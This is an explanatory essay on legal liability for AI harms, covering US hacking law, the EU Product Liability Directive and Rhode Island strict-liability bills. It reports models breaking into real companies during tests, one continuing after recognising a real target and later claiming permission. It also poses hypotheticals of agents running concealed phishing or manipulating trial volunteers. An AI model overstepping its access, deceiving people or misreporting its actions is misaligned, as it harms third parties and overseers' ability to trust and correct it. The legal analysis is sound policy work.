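The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes hacking a federal crime and lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. It is attractive to a company with only financial losses because its definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in and checking for damage. The Act also covers lost revenue, but only if an interruption of service caused it.

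The relevant provisions require someone to have accessed a computer intentionally and without authorisation, and the intent requirement is difficult to apply to break-ins by AI models. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system caused the intrusion. They suggest that a developer could be liable under a recklessness provision if it switched off a model's safeguards but left the model some connection to the outside world.

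That argument probably reads the provision too broadly. The provision covers a defendant who causes damage recklessly, but only if the defendant intended the access. In both precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite, the defendant did intend it. Robert Morris released a self-copying program in 1988 that did far more harm than he expected, but he meant it to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent an update to its customers' cars. The developers in these incidents, by contrast, meant their models to attack simulated machines.

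A victim might still succeed if an employee knew that a model was inside a stranger's system and let it continue. Missed warning signs suggest carelessness, or at most recklessness about access, and neither is enough for a claim to succeed. The Act also bars civil claims for negligent software design, and a developer would cite that bar against any claim that was really about a badly built test.

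In August 2026 a US appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to win a CFAA claim over AI agents made by Perplexity, another AI company. As Independent Tribune points out, those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on a model that no user had instructed. Britain's equivalent law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm online.

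### Whether a model is like an employee

An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If the same rule covered AI models, victims would no longer need to show that the developer had set up the test badly.

One part of the rule distinguishes an employee who does the job badly from one who acts for purposes of their own, and the models would easily fit the first description. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued any goal beyond the exercises they had been given, although in some cases they tried to stop. It also called Claude Mythos 5's assessment of its situation "not only biased but also negligent".

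Comparing the model to an employee could also supply the intent that is otherwise missing, because courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning and continued the attack. A human tester who did that would have accessed the computer intentionally, and the employer might well be liable under the CFAA. The developer would still have a defence, because when researchers questioned the model afterwards, it usually said it had permission.

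American law does not currently treat software as an employee. An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee committed, and a model is not a legal person that can commit one. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement on agency describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A developer that uses an instrument carelessly is liable for negligence, so the rule on financial loss still applies to the victim's claim.

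Under California's Assembly Bill 316, a company that developed or used an AI system can no longer escape liability by blaming the technology itself, according to the Independent Tribune. But the victim must still prove negligence or some other wrong.

### A loss of $7 million

Suppose a model under test breaks into a retailer's network but damages no files. The retailer spends $2 million checking its systems. It loses $1 million in sales while its website is offline for the checks, and another $4 million because customers read about the break-in and shop elsewhere.

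| Claim | The $2m of checks | The $5m of lost sales | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, under the general rule | Nothing | Nothing | The loss is purely economic |
| Negligence, with New Jersey's exception | Possibly all | Possibly some or all | Showing that the developer could have identified this retailer |
| Trespass, in California | Nothing | Nothing | The computers still work properly |
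| CFAA | $2m | Probably the $1m from the outage | Proving intentional access |
| California's computer crime statute | $2m | Uncertain | Proving knowing access |

California's statute is unusually helpful to computer owners because it expressly lets them recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, even if nothing was altered.

If the retailer won under the CFAA, it would recover $3 million of its $7 million loss, or 43%. If its chance of proving intent were one in four, the developer's expected share of the loss, *s* in the earlier formula, would be about 11%. Sealing the test better would then save the developer money only if it prevented more than nine dollars of harm for every dollar spent. Liability insurance might not cover an accident outside any sale, but a large developer can afford sums like these without it.

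If the model had destroyed some of the retailer's records, a negligence claim might cover the cost of restoring them and the sales lost while they were missing. The claim probably would not cover the $4 million, because those customers left in response to the news of the break-in.

The retailer's customers could also sue if the model had copied their details. But if those details never left the developer's test records, many of the customers would probably lack standing in federal court, as most of the class did in *TransUnion*.

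### Telling the victim

A company that never learns of a break-in cannot claim for it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law does not require the developer or the state to tell the organisation that was harmed. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's annual summaries must be anonymous. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report.

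Developers probably did not have to report most of the 2026 break-ins. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. Whether OpenAI had to report is more open to argument, because its models got past the barriers around their test.

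Data breach laws require the business that held the data to notify people if an intruder takes certain kinds of their personal information. The business can't do this until it knows about the intrusion. The developer has the records that show what happened, but these laws usually don't require it to send them to outsiders.

Victims therefore depend largely on the developer choosing to search its records and tell them. Anthropic began notifying the three organisations covered by its July disclosure within three days of identifying the incidents. The organisation whose systems Claude Opus 4.6 entered in January waited about seven months to be told, because Anthropic's first search missed the incident.

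## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, including software and AI systems. It settles several points that American victims have to argue case by case, such as whether software is a product.

The directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December in the original text. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones.

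### Which countries have adopted it

A directive tells national governments what their laws must achieve, and victims normally sue under the national law. Governments had until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the Product Liability Directive. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the new German rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

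Eleven other countries had draft laws by late summer: Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania had begun work but had not published drafts. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

A country's delay in adopting the directive can hurt victims, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company before the country has adopted it. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who still suffers a loss because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

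### What a third party gains

Any natural person who suffers damage covered by the directive can claim compensation, whether or not they bought or used the product. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of data. National law determines whether relatives can also claim and sets the amount of compensation for pain and suffering.

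Under the directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information does not count as a product, so it is unclear whether a developer is liable for a chatbot's bad advice. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The EU's highest court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice should be treated the same way, while a victim could reply that the software itself malfunctioned.

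A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a user's lapse of concentration, and cannot make an unsafe product acceptable by adding a warning. Both rules would have helped the couple hit by the Tesla in Key Largo, but they may do less for the victims of a chatbot user's crime. One passage of the directive's preamble ties foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which a developer would probably quote in its defence.

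If the product was defective, the company owes full compensation even when someone else contributed to the harm. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the Key Largo victims all of their losses instead of 33%, so *s* for a successful claim would have been 100% even without punitive damages. National law cannot cap the company's liability, and a contract cannot exclude it.

### Evidence and presumptions

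Victims still have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways.

Under the directive, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider the protection of trade secrets. The court can also require the company to compile scattered records and present them in a form that is easy to understand. The law firm Reed Smith expects disclosure to make a large difference in countries where parties have traditionally had little access to each other's documents.

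The second is a set of presumptions, which the defendant may rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Leaving out legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule.
- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.
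- The court presumes a defect, causation or both if proof would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely.

The last presumption matters most for AI. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% probable that a fault in a model caused an accident. A national court that normally requires near certainty would reject the claim, but under this presumption it could find for the victim unless the company proved otherwise. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, so courts may disagree about the threshold. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make the presumption easier to use than the directive does, and Reed Smith doubts that EU law allows this.

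Judge Bloom did not treat the defect as proven when Tesla's crash data was missing. Under the directive's rule on withheld evidence, a European court that had ordered Tesla to disclose the data would have to presume the defect, and Tesla would then have to disprove it. But a claimant must first learn enough to make a plausible claim, which may be hard for someone who does not know that AI was involved.

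### Developers outside the EU

A victim can sue an American developer directly. The victim can also sue some businesses in the EU, including the importer and the developer's authorised representative, which has a written mandate to perform specified tasks for the developer. If neither exists, the victim can sue a company that stores, packs or ships the product. If the victim cannot identify any liable business in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

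These rules were designed for shipped goods, and a developer that sells access to a model over the internet may have no importer or warehouse in Europe. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, generally requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who might then be liable under the directive too. The victim would then have someone in Europe to sue, though the representative may not have much money.

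Businesses that sell a product under their own name count as manufacturers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. If the product contains a defective model, the victim can generally sue both the company that sold the finished product and the model's developer.

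### Updates, learning and time limits

Manufacturers can ordinarily avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within their control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can still send updates. A developer that designs a system that can learn unexpected behaviour after sale also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

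This gives developers a reason to keep fixing products they have already sold. But if the owner fails to install a safety update, the manufacturer may escape liability for the missing update, and an injured bystander may have to sue the owner in negligence.

Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company they could sue. Their right to compensation also ends 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new 10-year period. An AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification, but an ordinary update does not.

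### What the directive leaves out

Companies cannot claim for their own losses under the directive. It also excludes damage to property used only for work, and to data used for work even if the owner also uses it privately. The companies that AI models broke into during tests would therefore receive no compensation under the directive. A developer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which may protect it when an unreleased model escapes from a laboratory test.

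The directive does not allow claims for pure economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone. If someone used Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, she would need a medically recognised psychological injury to claim. A man rejected by a hiring system because of his ethnicity could not claim for the rejection. Both may have claims under other laws.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. Software supplied in exchange for personal data can still count as commercial.

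Finally, a company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. This defence should fail whenever a known kind of test would have revealed the defect, even if the company's own staff were unaware of it. AI developers may be tempted to use it because nobody fully understands how large models reach their outputs, but they must show that the defect itself was undiscoverable. Countries may depart from the defence in some circumstances. Finland has long excluded it and plans to continue, according to Reed Smith.

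### A cyclist in Lyon

Suppose France has adopted the directive, and in 2027 a supermarket in Lyon buys delivery robots from a manufacturer in Texas. The manufacturer built the robots around an American developer's model, and a Belgian company imports them. A robot facing low evening sun turns into a cycle lane and hits a translator cycling home. She breaks her wrist and loses €12,000 of work, and the collision destroys her €1,500 bicycle.

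She shows the court a witness's video and reports of two similar accidents. The court orders the manufacturer and the developer to disclose the robot's records and their test results, which suggest that the model often misses cyclists in low sun. If she proves that defect, the court can presume it caused the collision. If the records are too complex to settle the matter, she can show that the defect is likely and ask the court to presume it.

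She can then recover the full €13,500, plus whatever French law allows for pain and suffering, from any of the liable companies. The Belgian importer may be the most convenient to sue, since she can enforce a French judgment far more easily in Belgium than in Texas.

Each row below changes one fact and leaves the others as they were.

| Fact changed | Result under the directive |
|---|---|
| The fault arrived in an update after the sale | She still wins, because the manufacturer controlled the software |
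| A hacker used a security flaw to steer the robot into her | She still wins in full, if the flaw made the robot defective |
| The model worked, but the manufacturer had fitted a poor camera | She wins against the manufacturer and the importer, but not the developer |
| The developer had given the model away outside any commercial activity | She wins against the manufacturer and the importer, but not the developer |
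| She was looking at her phone | The court may reduce her damages or refuse them |
| The supermarket had failed to install a safety update, and the missing update was the only defect | She probably loses, and must sue the supermarket in negligence |
| Nobody could have discovered the fault | She loses, unless French law excludes this defence |
| The robot missed her but blocked the road, costing her a €12,000 contract | She loses, because her loss is purely economic |

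If the robot had damaged only a bicycle belonging to a courier company, the company could not claim under the directive either.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence and other fault-based claims easier to prove. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* lists the directive's main tools as court-ordered disclosure by AI providers and a presumption of causation under certain conditions.

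The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered many victims whom the product rules exclude, because it applied to companies as well as people and to any loss that national law recognised. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI system discriminated against. The applicant would still have had to show fault, for example that the employer had ignored a legal duty to monitor the system. If that failure had probably affected the system's output, the court could then have presumed a causal link between the two.

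BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, objected in 2022 that this was too weak because consumers would still have to prove fault. The technology industry wanted simpler rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The law firm Reed Smith, which advises businesses, argued in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* that ordinary civil liability and the new product rules should be enough. They are enough for the cyclist, but the applicant cannot use the product rules and would have only national law.

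In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have played a part, but that the proposal was already in difficulty. The law firm Wiggin reports that Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the file, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech". Some lawmakers and governments tried to save the proposal, but the Commission had formally withdrawn it by the end of July (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*).

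The break-ins during testing revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, says some members of the European Parliament think the incidents exposed gaps in the law. At a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Commission also defended the withdrawal, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

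Kokalari's answer does more to prevent harm than to compensate victims. Regulators can use the AI Act to demand information from developers and fine them, which may prevent some break-ins, but the fines do not pay for victims' repairs. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, so developers' critics are no longer the only people who support new rules.

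## Rhode Island's bill for people who are not users

Under the European directive, victims must show that a product was defective. Rhode Island legislators have proposed asking instead whether the AI system did something for which a human would be liable. If it did, and no user was to blame, the developer would have to pay damages no matter how careful it had been.

Representative Lauren Carson and two colleagues introduced the House bill, H 5224, in January 2025. Senator Victoria Gu sponsored a Senate version, S 358, which Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, helped design. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Gu meant the bill to address accidents in which a system causes harm that its user never intended. In such cases, the victim has little chance of winning a lawsuit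 against the user, who did nothing wrong, and would struggle to prove that the developer was careless.

### When the developer would pay

The text of H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), makes a developer strictly liable if all of these conditions hold:

- The model is large. Training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million, or it is a copy or a modified version of such a model.
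- The injured person was not using it.
- The injury would count as actual harm in an ordinary negligence case. The bill excludes defamation.
- The model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind", and this was both the factual and the proximate cause of the injury.
- Neither the user nor any business that modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

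This is close to treating the model as the developer's employee, which American law does not currently do.

It is unclear whether a victim could claim for pure economic loss. Courts usually reject such claims in negligence because the defendant had no duty to prevent the loss, not because losing money is harmless. A victim could therefore argue that the loss meets the bill's requirement of actual harm. A developer would reply that the legislature never meant to abolish such an old limit without mentioning it.

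Many wrongs also depend on what the wrongdoer was thinking. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive. Under the bill, if a human who acted as the model did would have had that intention, the court presumes that the model had it too. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence, such as records showing that the model treated a false figure as correct. But the developer must persuade the jury, and it cannot argue that AI systems cannot have mental states.

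The developer has two defences. It can show that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. A model that missed a fracture on an X-ray would meet that standard if a competent radiologist would also have missed it. The developer can also show that the injury came from a "capabilities failure", in which the model performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a human. If a city used a model to forecast floods and the model missed one that no careful forecaster could have predicted, people whose homes flooded would get nothing from the developer under the bill.

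Both defences overlap with the requirement that the conduct would be wrongful in a human. In the 2025 bill, they mainly make the developer prove its side of the argument. The comparison with humans also limits how much safety the bill encourages, because a machine need only be as safe as a careful person, even if it could cheaply be made ten times safer.

### A phishing scheme that nobody asked for

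In Weil's *The case for AI liability* (2025), a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails that trick people into giving up personal details, then steal their identities. It hides what it is doing, so even a careful user would not notice.

Suppose the agent runs on a model large enough to be covered, and a retired teacher who never used the model loses $30,000 this way. A human who sent those emails would have meant to deceive her and would have committed fraud. The user wanted an honest business and could not have foreseen the scheme. Neither defence helps the developer, because people who run businesses are expected not to steal. If the bill covers financial loss, the developer owes her $30,000. Under ordinary negligence law, she would have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken that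 would have prevented the theft.

Now suppose the user had told the agent to send phishing emails. The teacher's loss would be the same, but she could not use the bill, because the user intended the fraud. She could sue the user, if she could find them, or try to prove the developer was negligent. For the same reason, the bill would do little for the families in Tumbler Ridge or the women in Grok's images.

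The break-ins during testing are harder to classify. No customer asked for them, and a human who did the same could be guilty of hacking. But the developer running the test was arguably the model's user. If so, it would be strictly liable only for break-ins it could not have anticipated. If it could have anticipated one, the last condition would not be met and the victim would have to prove negligence.

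### The 2026 version

Carson and three colleagues introduced a revised bill, H 8052, in February 2026. The new bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), kept the comparison with a human and the presumption about mental states but changed much of the rest.

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models that cost over $100 million to train, and versions of them | Any AI system |
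| Who can claim | Only people who were not using the model | Anyone, including users |
| The user's part | The user must not have intended or reasonably been able to anticipate the conduct | The user must not have intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
| What the defences defeat | The new strict liability claim | Every claim, including claims under existing law |

The last change could leave some third parties worse off than they would be without the bill. For example, suppose the delivery robot from the first section notices pedestrians about as well as a careful human courier does. Today, a pedestrian it hits could argue that the design was defective because a $200 camera would have prevented the accident. Under H 8052, the developer could defeat that claim by proving the robot met the human standard. The defences also still refer to a "covered model", a term H 8052 no longer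 defines, so a court would have to guess which systems they apply to.

None of the bills got past a committee. According to the legislation trackers FastDemocracy (*HB 5224*, 2025) and BillTrack50, committees recommended holding H 5224 for further study in February 2025, S 358 in March 2025, and H 8052 in March 2026. In Rhode Island, this usually means a bill will not pass that year.

### Why Weil wants strict liability

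Weil's argument begins with the market failure described earlier, which gives developers too little reason to protect third parties. He then argues that negligence law examines too little of what a developer does. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), Weil predicts that courts will likewise ask whether a developer skipped an established safety technique, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

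Weil thinks the established techniques don't work well enough, and he cites leading experts who think that making future systems safe will take major technical breakthroughs. Under negligence law, a developer could therefore do everything its competitors do, release a dangerous model, and owe nothing to the people it hurts. Weil does not expect product liability to cover these cases, because its main tests resemble negligence.

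In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should class developing frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, as it does blasting rock with dynamite or keeping a tiger. This would extend an existing form of strict liability, under which people who engage in such activities must pay for the resulting injuries even if they took every reasonable precaution.

Under the usual American test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care and it is not in common use. Driving fails the test because nearly everyone does it. Whether AI passes may depend on whether a court describes the activity as using AI, which more than a billion people do, or as training frontier models, which only a few companies do.

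The requirement about reasonable care is also hard to meet. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the manufacturer that shipped it, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough. A developer could make the same argument about any AI accident that better testing would have prevented, including most of the 2026 break-ins. Weil's argument is strongest for behaviour that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

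Treating AI development as abnormally dangerous could also help more victims than the Rhode Island bills would. Weil complains that, under current law, a developer that did the standard safety work would probably owe nothing if someone bypassed its model's safeguards to run a huge scam. The 2025 bill would not change this, because the scammer intended the harm.

### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

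Strict liability works only if the developer can pay. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If a model killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, so the developer would pay no more if the model killed two million. It would pay nothing if the model killed everyone, because no one would be left to sue.

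Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay for such risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them. He imagines a drug company using an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The drug company didn't want the system to manipulate anyone. With a better understanding of its situation, such a system might have hidden its tendency to deceive until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the responsible company pay for the volunteers' losses, plus punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster.

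As Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the companies that create and deploy AI systems should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. If *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *L* is the loss that nobody could collect, and *w* is the chance of the warning accident, the extra award is

*p* × *L* ÷ *w*.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of $10 trillion, none of which anyone could collect. The expected harm is

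0.000001 × $10 trillion = $10 million.

If the warning accident has a 1% chance of happening, the extra award is

$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion.

Before releasing the model, the developer faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, an expected cost of $10 million. It now has a reason to spend up to $10 million to remove a risk it would otherwise have ignored.

The award grows quickly if warning accidents are rarer:

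| Chance of a warning accident | Warning accidents per catastrophe | Extra award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $1 trillion |

No developer could pay the award in the last row out of its ordinary funds, and Weil accepts this limit. He estimates that 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe would let courts deal with harms 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable harm, but that ten warnings would probably not be enough. If warnings are rare, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must.

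A developer might also prevent the warning accident without preventing the catastrophe. It could train the model never to manipulate patients in clinical trials but do nothing to stop it from deceiving people elsewhere. If this cut the chance of the accident to one in 1,000 and the award stayed at $1 billion, the developer's expected payment would fall from $10 million to $1 million while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil would make the award depend heavily on how closely the two harms are connected, so that a developer pays most when preventing the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. The court would then have to estimate the strength of that connection as well.

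### Whether a court could make the award

Judges and juries often estimate uncertain quantities, such as what an injured child would have earned. For that they can look at the earnings of millions of other people, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to consult. If one expert put the chance at one in a million and another at one in 10,000, the award in the example would be either $1 billion or $100 billion. Expert opinions about AI risk differ by more than that. Weil wants technical researchers to develop better methods for estimating these risks, but until they do, the size of an award could depend mainly on which expert the jury believed.

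Current law would probably not allow the award anyway. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil counts the limits on punitive damages as one of the two main ways current law falls short. Most states allow these damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, but Weil would allow them without malice or recklessness. A state legislature could change that rule, but not the limits the US Supreme Court has found in the Constitution.

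In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the people in the clinical trial lost $5 million, a $1 billion award would be 200 times their loss. An award of nine times their loss would be $45 million, which would reduce the developer's expected payment for the catastrophic risk from $10 million to $450,000, less than 5% of the expected harm.

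The Court has sometimes considered potential harm when reviewing punitive damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a fraudulent legal claim that had cost its target only $19,000, partly because the scheme could have cost the target millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), brought by a smoker's widow, it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. Nearly all of Weil's extra award concerns such people. A law that charged developers a fee for the risk, or required them to insure against it, would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

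In *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024), the economists Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua also examine whether companies should sometimes pay more than the harm from an ordinary accident. They model a company that sells a partly autonomous product, such as a self-driving car. The AI and its human user can both cause accidents that hurt third parties, and the AI also carries a small risk of a disaster too large to pay for. The company chooses how much the AI does by itself and how much to spend on making it safer.

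Because the company will never pay for the disaster in full, it has a reason to give the AI too much autonomy. Chen and Hua find that charging more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can correct this. If each extra task given to the AI causes $100 of ordinary harm and adds $20 of expected harm from a disaster, charging the company $120 for the ordinary harm would make it face the full cost. Chen and Hua also find that the extra charge can benefit society overall even when it reduces spending on research.

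If the research makes accidents of every size less likely, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both research and autonomy. If it only prevents disasters, liability cannot do this, because the company saves nothing on ordinary accidents. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulations limiting the extreme risk can work better in that case. These findings support Weil's idea for risks that smaller accidents reveal, and his caution about risks that give no warning.

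### Open models and innovation

TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, opposed both House bills. Gilrein (2025) warned on its behalf in *HB 5224* that the threat of liability would "completely foreclose the possibility of open-sourcing large models", because developers cannot account for everything others might do with a published model.

This overstates the effect of the 2025 bill. A developer would not be strictly liable if someone used its published model for a crime, or if a business that modified the model could have anticipated the harm. The bill arguably doesn't cover a version that someone fine-tuned (trained further) for $5 million, because it cost too much to count as a derivative and too little to count as a new model. A developer would still have to pay when an innocent user ran a lightly modified copy that did something unexpected, and the developer could not recall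 that copy.

The objection is stronger against H 8052, which has no size threshold and treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer. A volunteer who publishes a small model could owe damages. A badly injured victim would also gain little from suing a volunteer, who probably has little money.

TechNet's other main arguments appear in Gilrein's *HB 8052* (2026). Gilrein claims that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety because a careful developer pays as much as a careless one. A careful developer does pay as much for the same injury, but it should have fewer injuries to pay for. The maker of the delivery robots, for instance, would fit the better camera if it had to pay for every injury.

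Gilrein also argues that AI systems have no intentions and that there is no settled human standard for a general-purpose model. The bills ask a court to decide only whether a human who acted the same way would have had those intentions, not whether the model really has them. The standard of care is a more serious problem. A court can compare a model that keeps accounts with a bookkeeper, but it would have less basis for comparison when a model does something no person could do, such as running thousands of conversations at once.

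The Rhode Island Business Coalition's *H.5224, An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) argued that deployers understand the risks of each use better than developers do, and that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it. The bill partly follows that principle, because the developer is not strictly liable if a deployer that modified the model could have anticipated the harm. When nobody could have anticipated it, only the developer can retrain the model.

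The Rhode Island Business Coalition also praised a start-up by two Brown University students that uses AI to improve medical billing, but admitted that the 2025 bill would not cover it. The coalition's 2026 letter repeated the example and still described the bill as limited to non-users, although H 8052 no longer had that limit. The coalition could have made the better argument that the new bill would treat such a start-up as a developer if the start-up fine-tuned a model.

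In reply to the general worry about innovation, Weil argues that developers will keep releasing models as long as the benefits exceed the harm. This assumes that a developer collects most of the benefits. Suppose a model that finds flaws in software is worth $100 million to society, earns its developer $20 million, and causes $30 million of injuries. Society would gain $70 million overall, but a developer that had to pay for every injury would lose $10 million and might not release the model. If the developer owed nothing, it would release the model, and the injured people would bear $30 million of losses for everyone else's benefit. A government subsidy could get the model released without leaving the injured people to bear those losses.

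Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, would rely more on contracts to decide who pays for AI accidents. Contracts can divide losses sensibly between a developer and its customers, but a bystander has not signed one. The terms a bystander would accept also depend on what they could claim without a contract, which tort law still has to settle first. Relying on contracts would make more sense if nearly all the harm fell on users, but the shootings, sexual images and break-ins of 2026 make that hard to believe.

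Ball agrees with Weil that the market gives companies too little reason to prevent catastrophes. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Ball's example of a cyberattack that uses a model from a company worth $800 billion and causes $5 trillion of damage. Even if the victims took everything the company had, they would recover only 16% of their losses.

### Risks that developers may not want to find

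In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale Law School professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. This is especially harmful because society relies heavily on developers to discover those risks.

Punitive damages for near-misses could make this worse, because a company's lawyers would prefer that nobody estimate the chance of catastrophe. In the example above, an employee's memo that put the chance at one in 10,000 instead of one in a million could raise the award from $1 billion to $100 billion.

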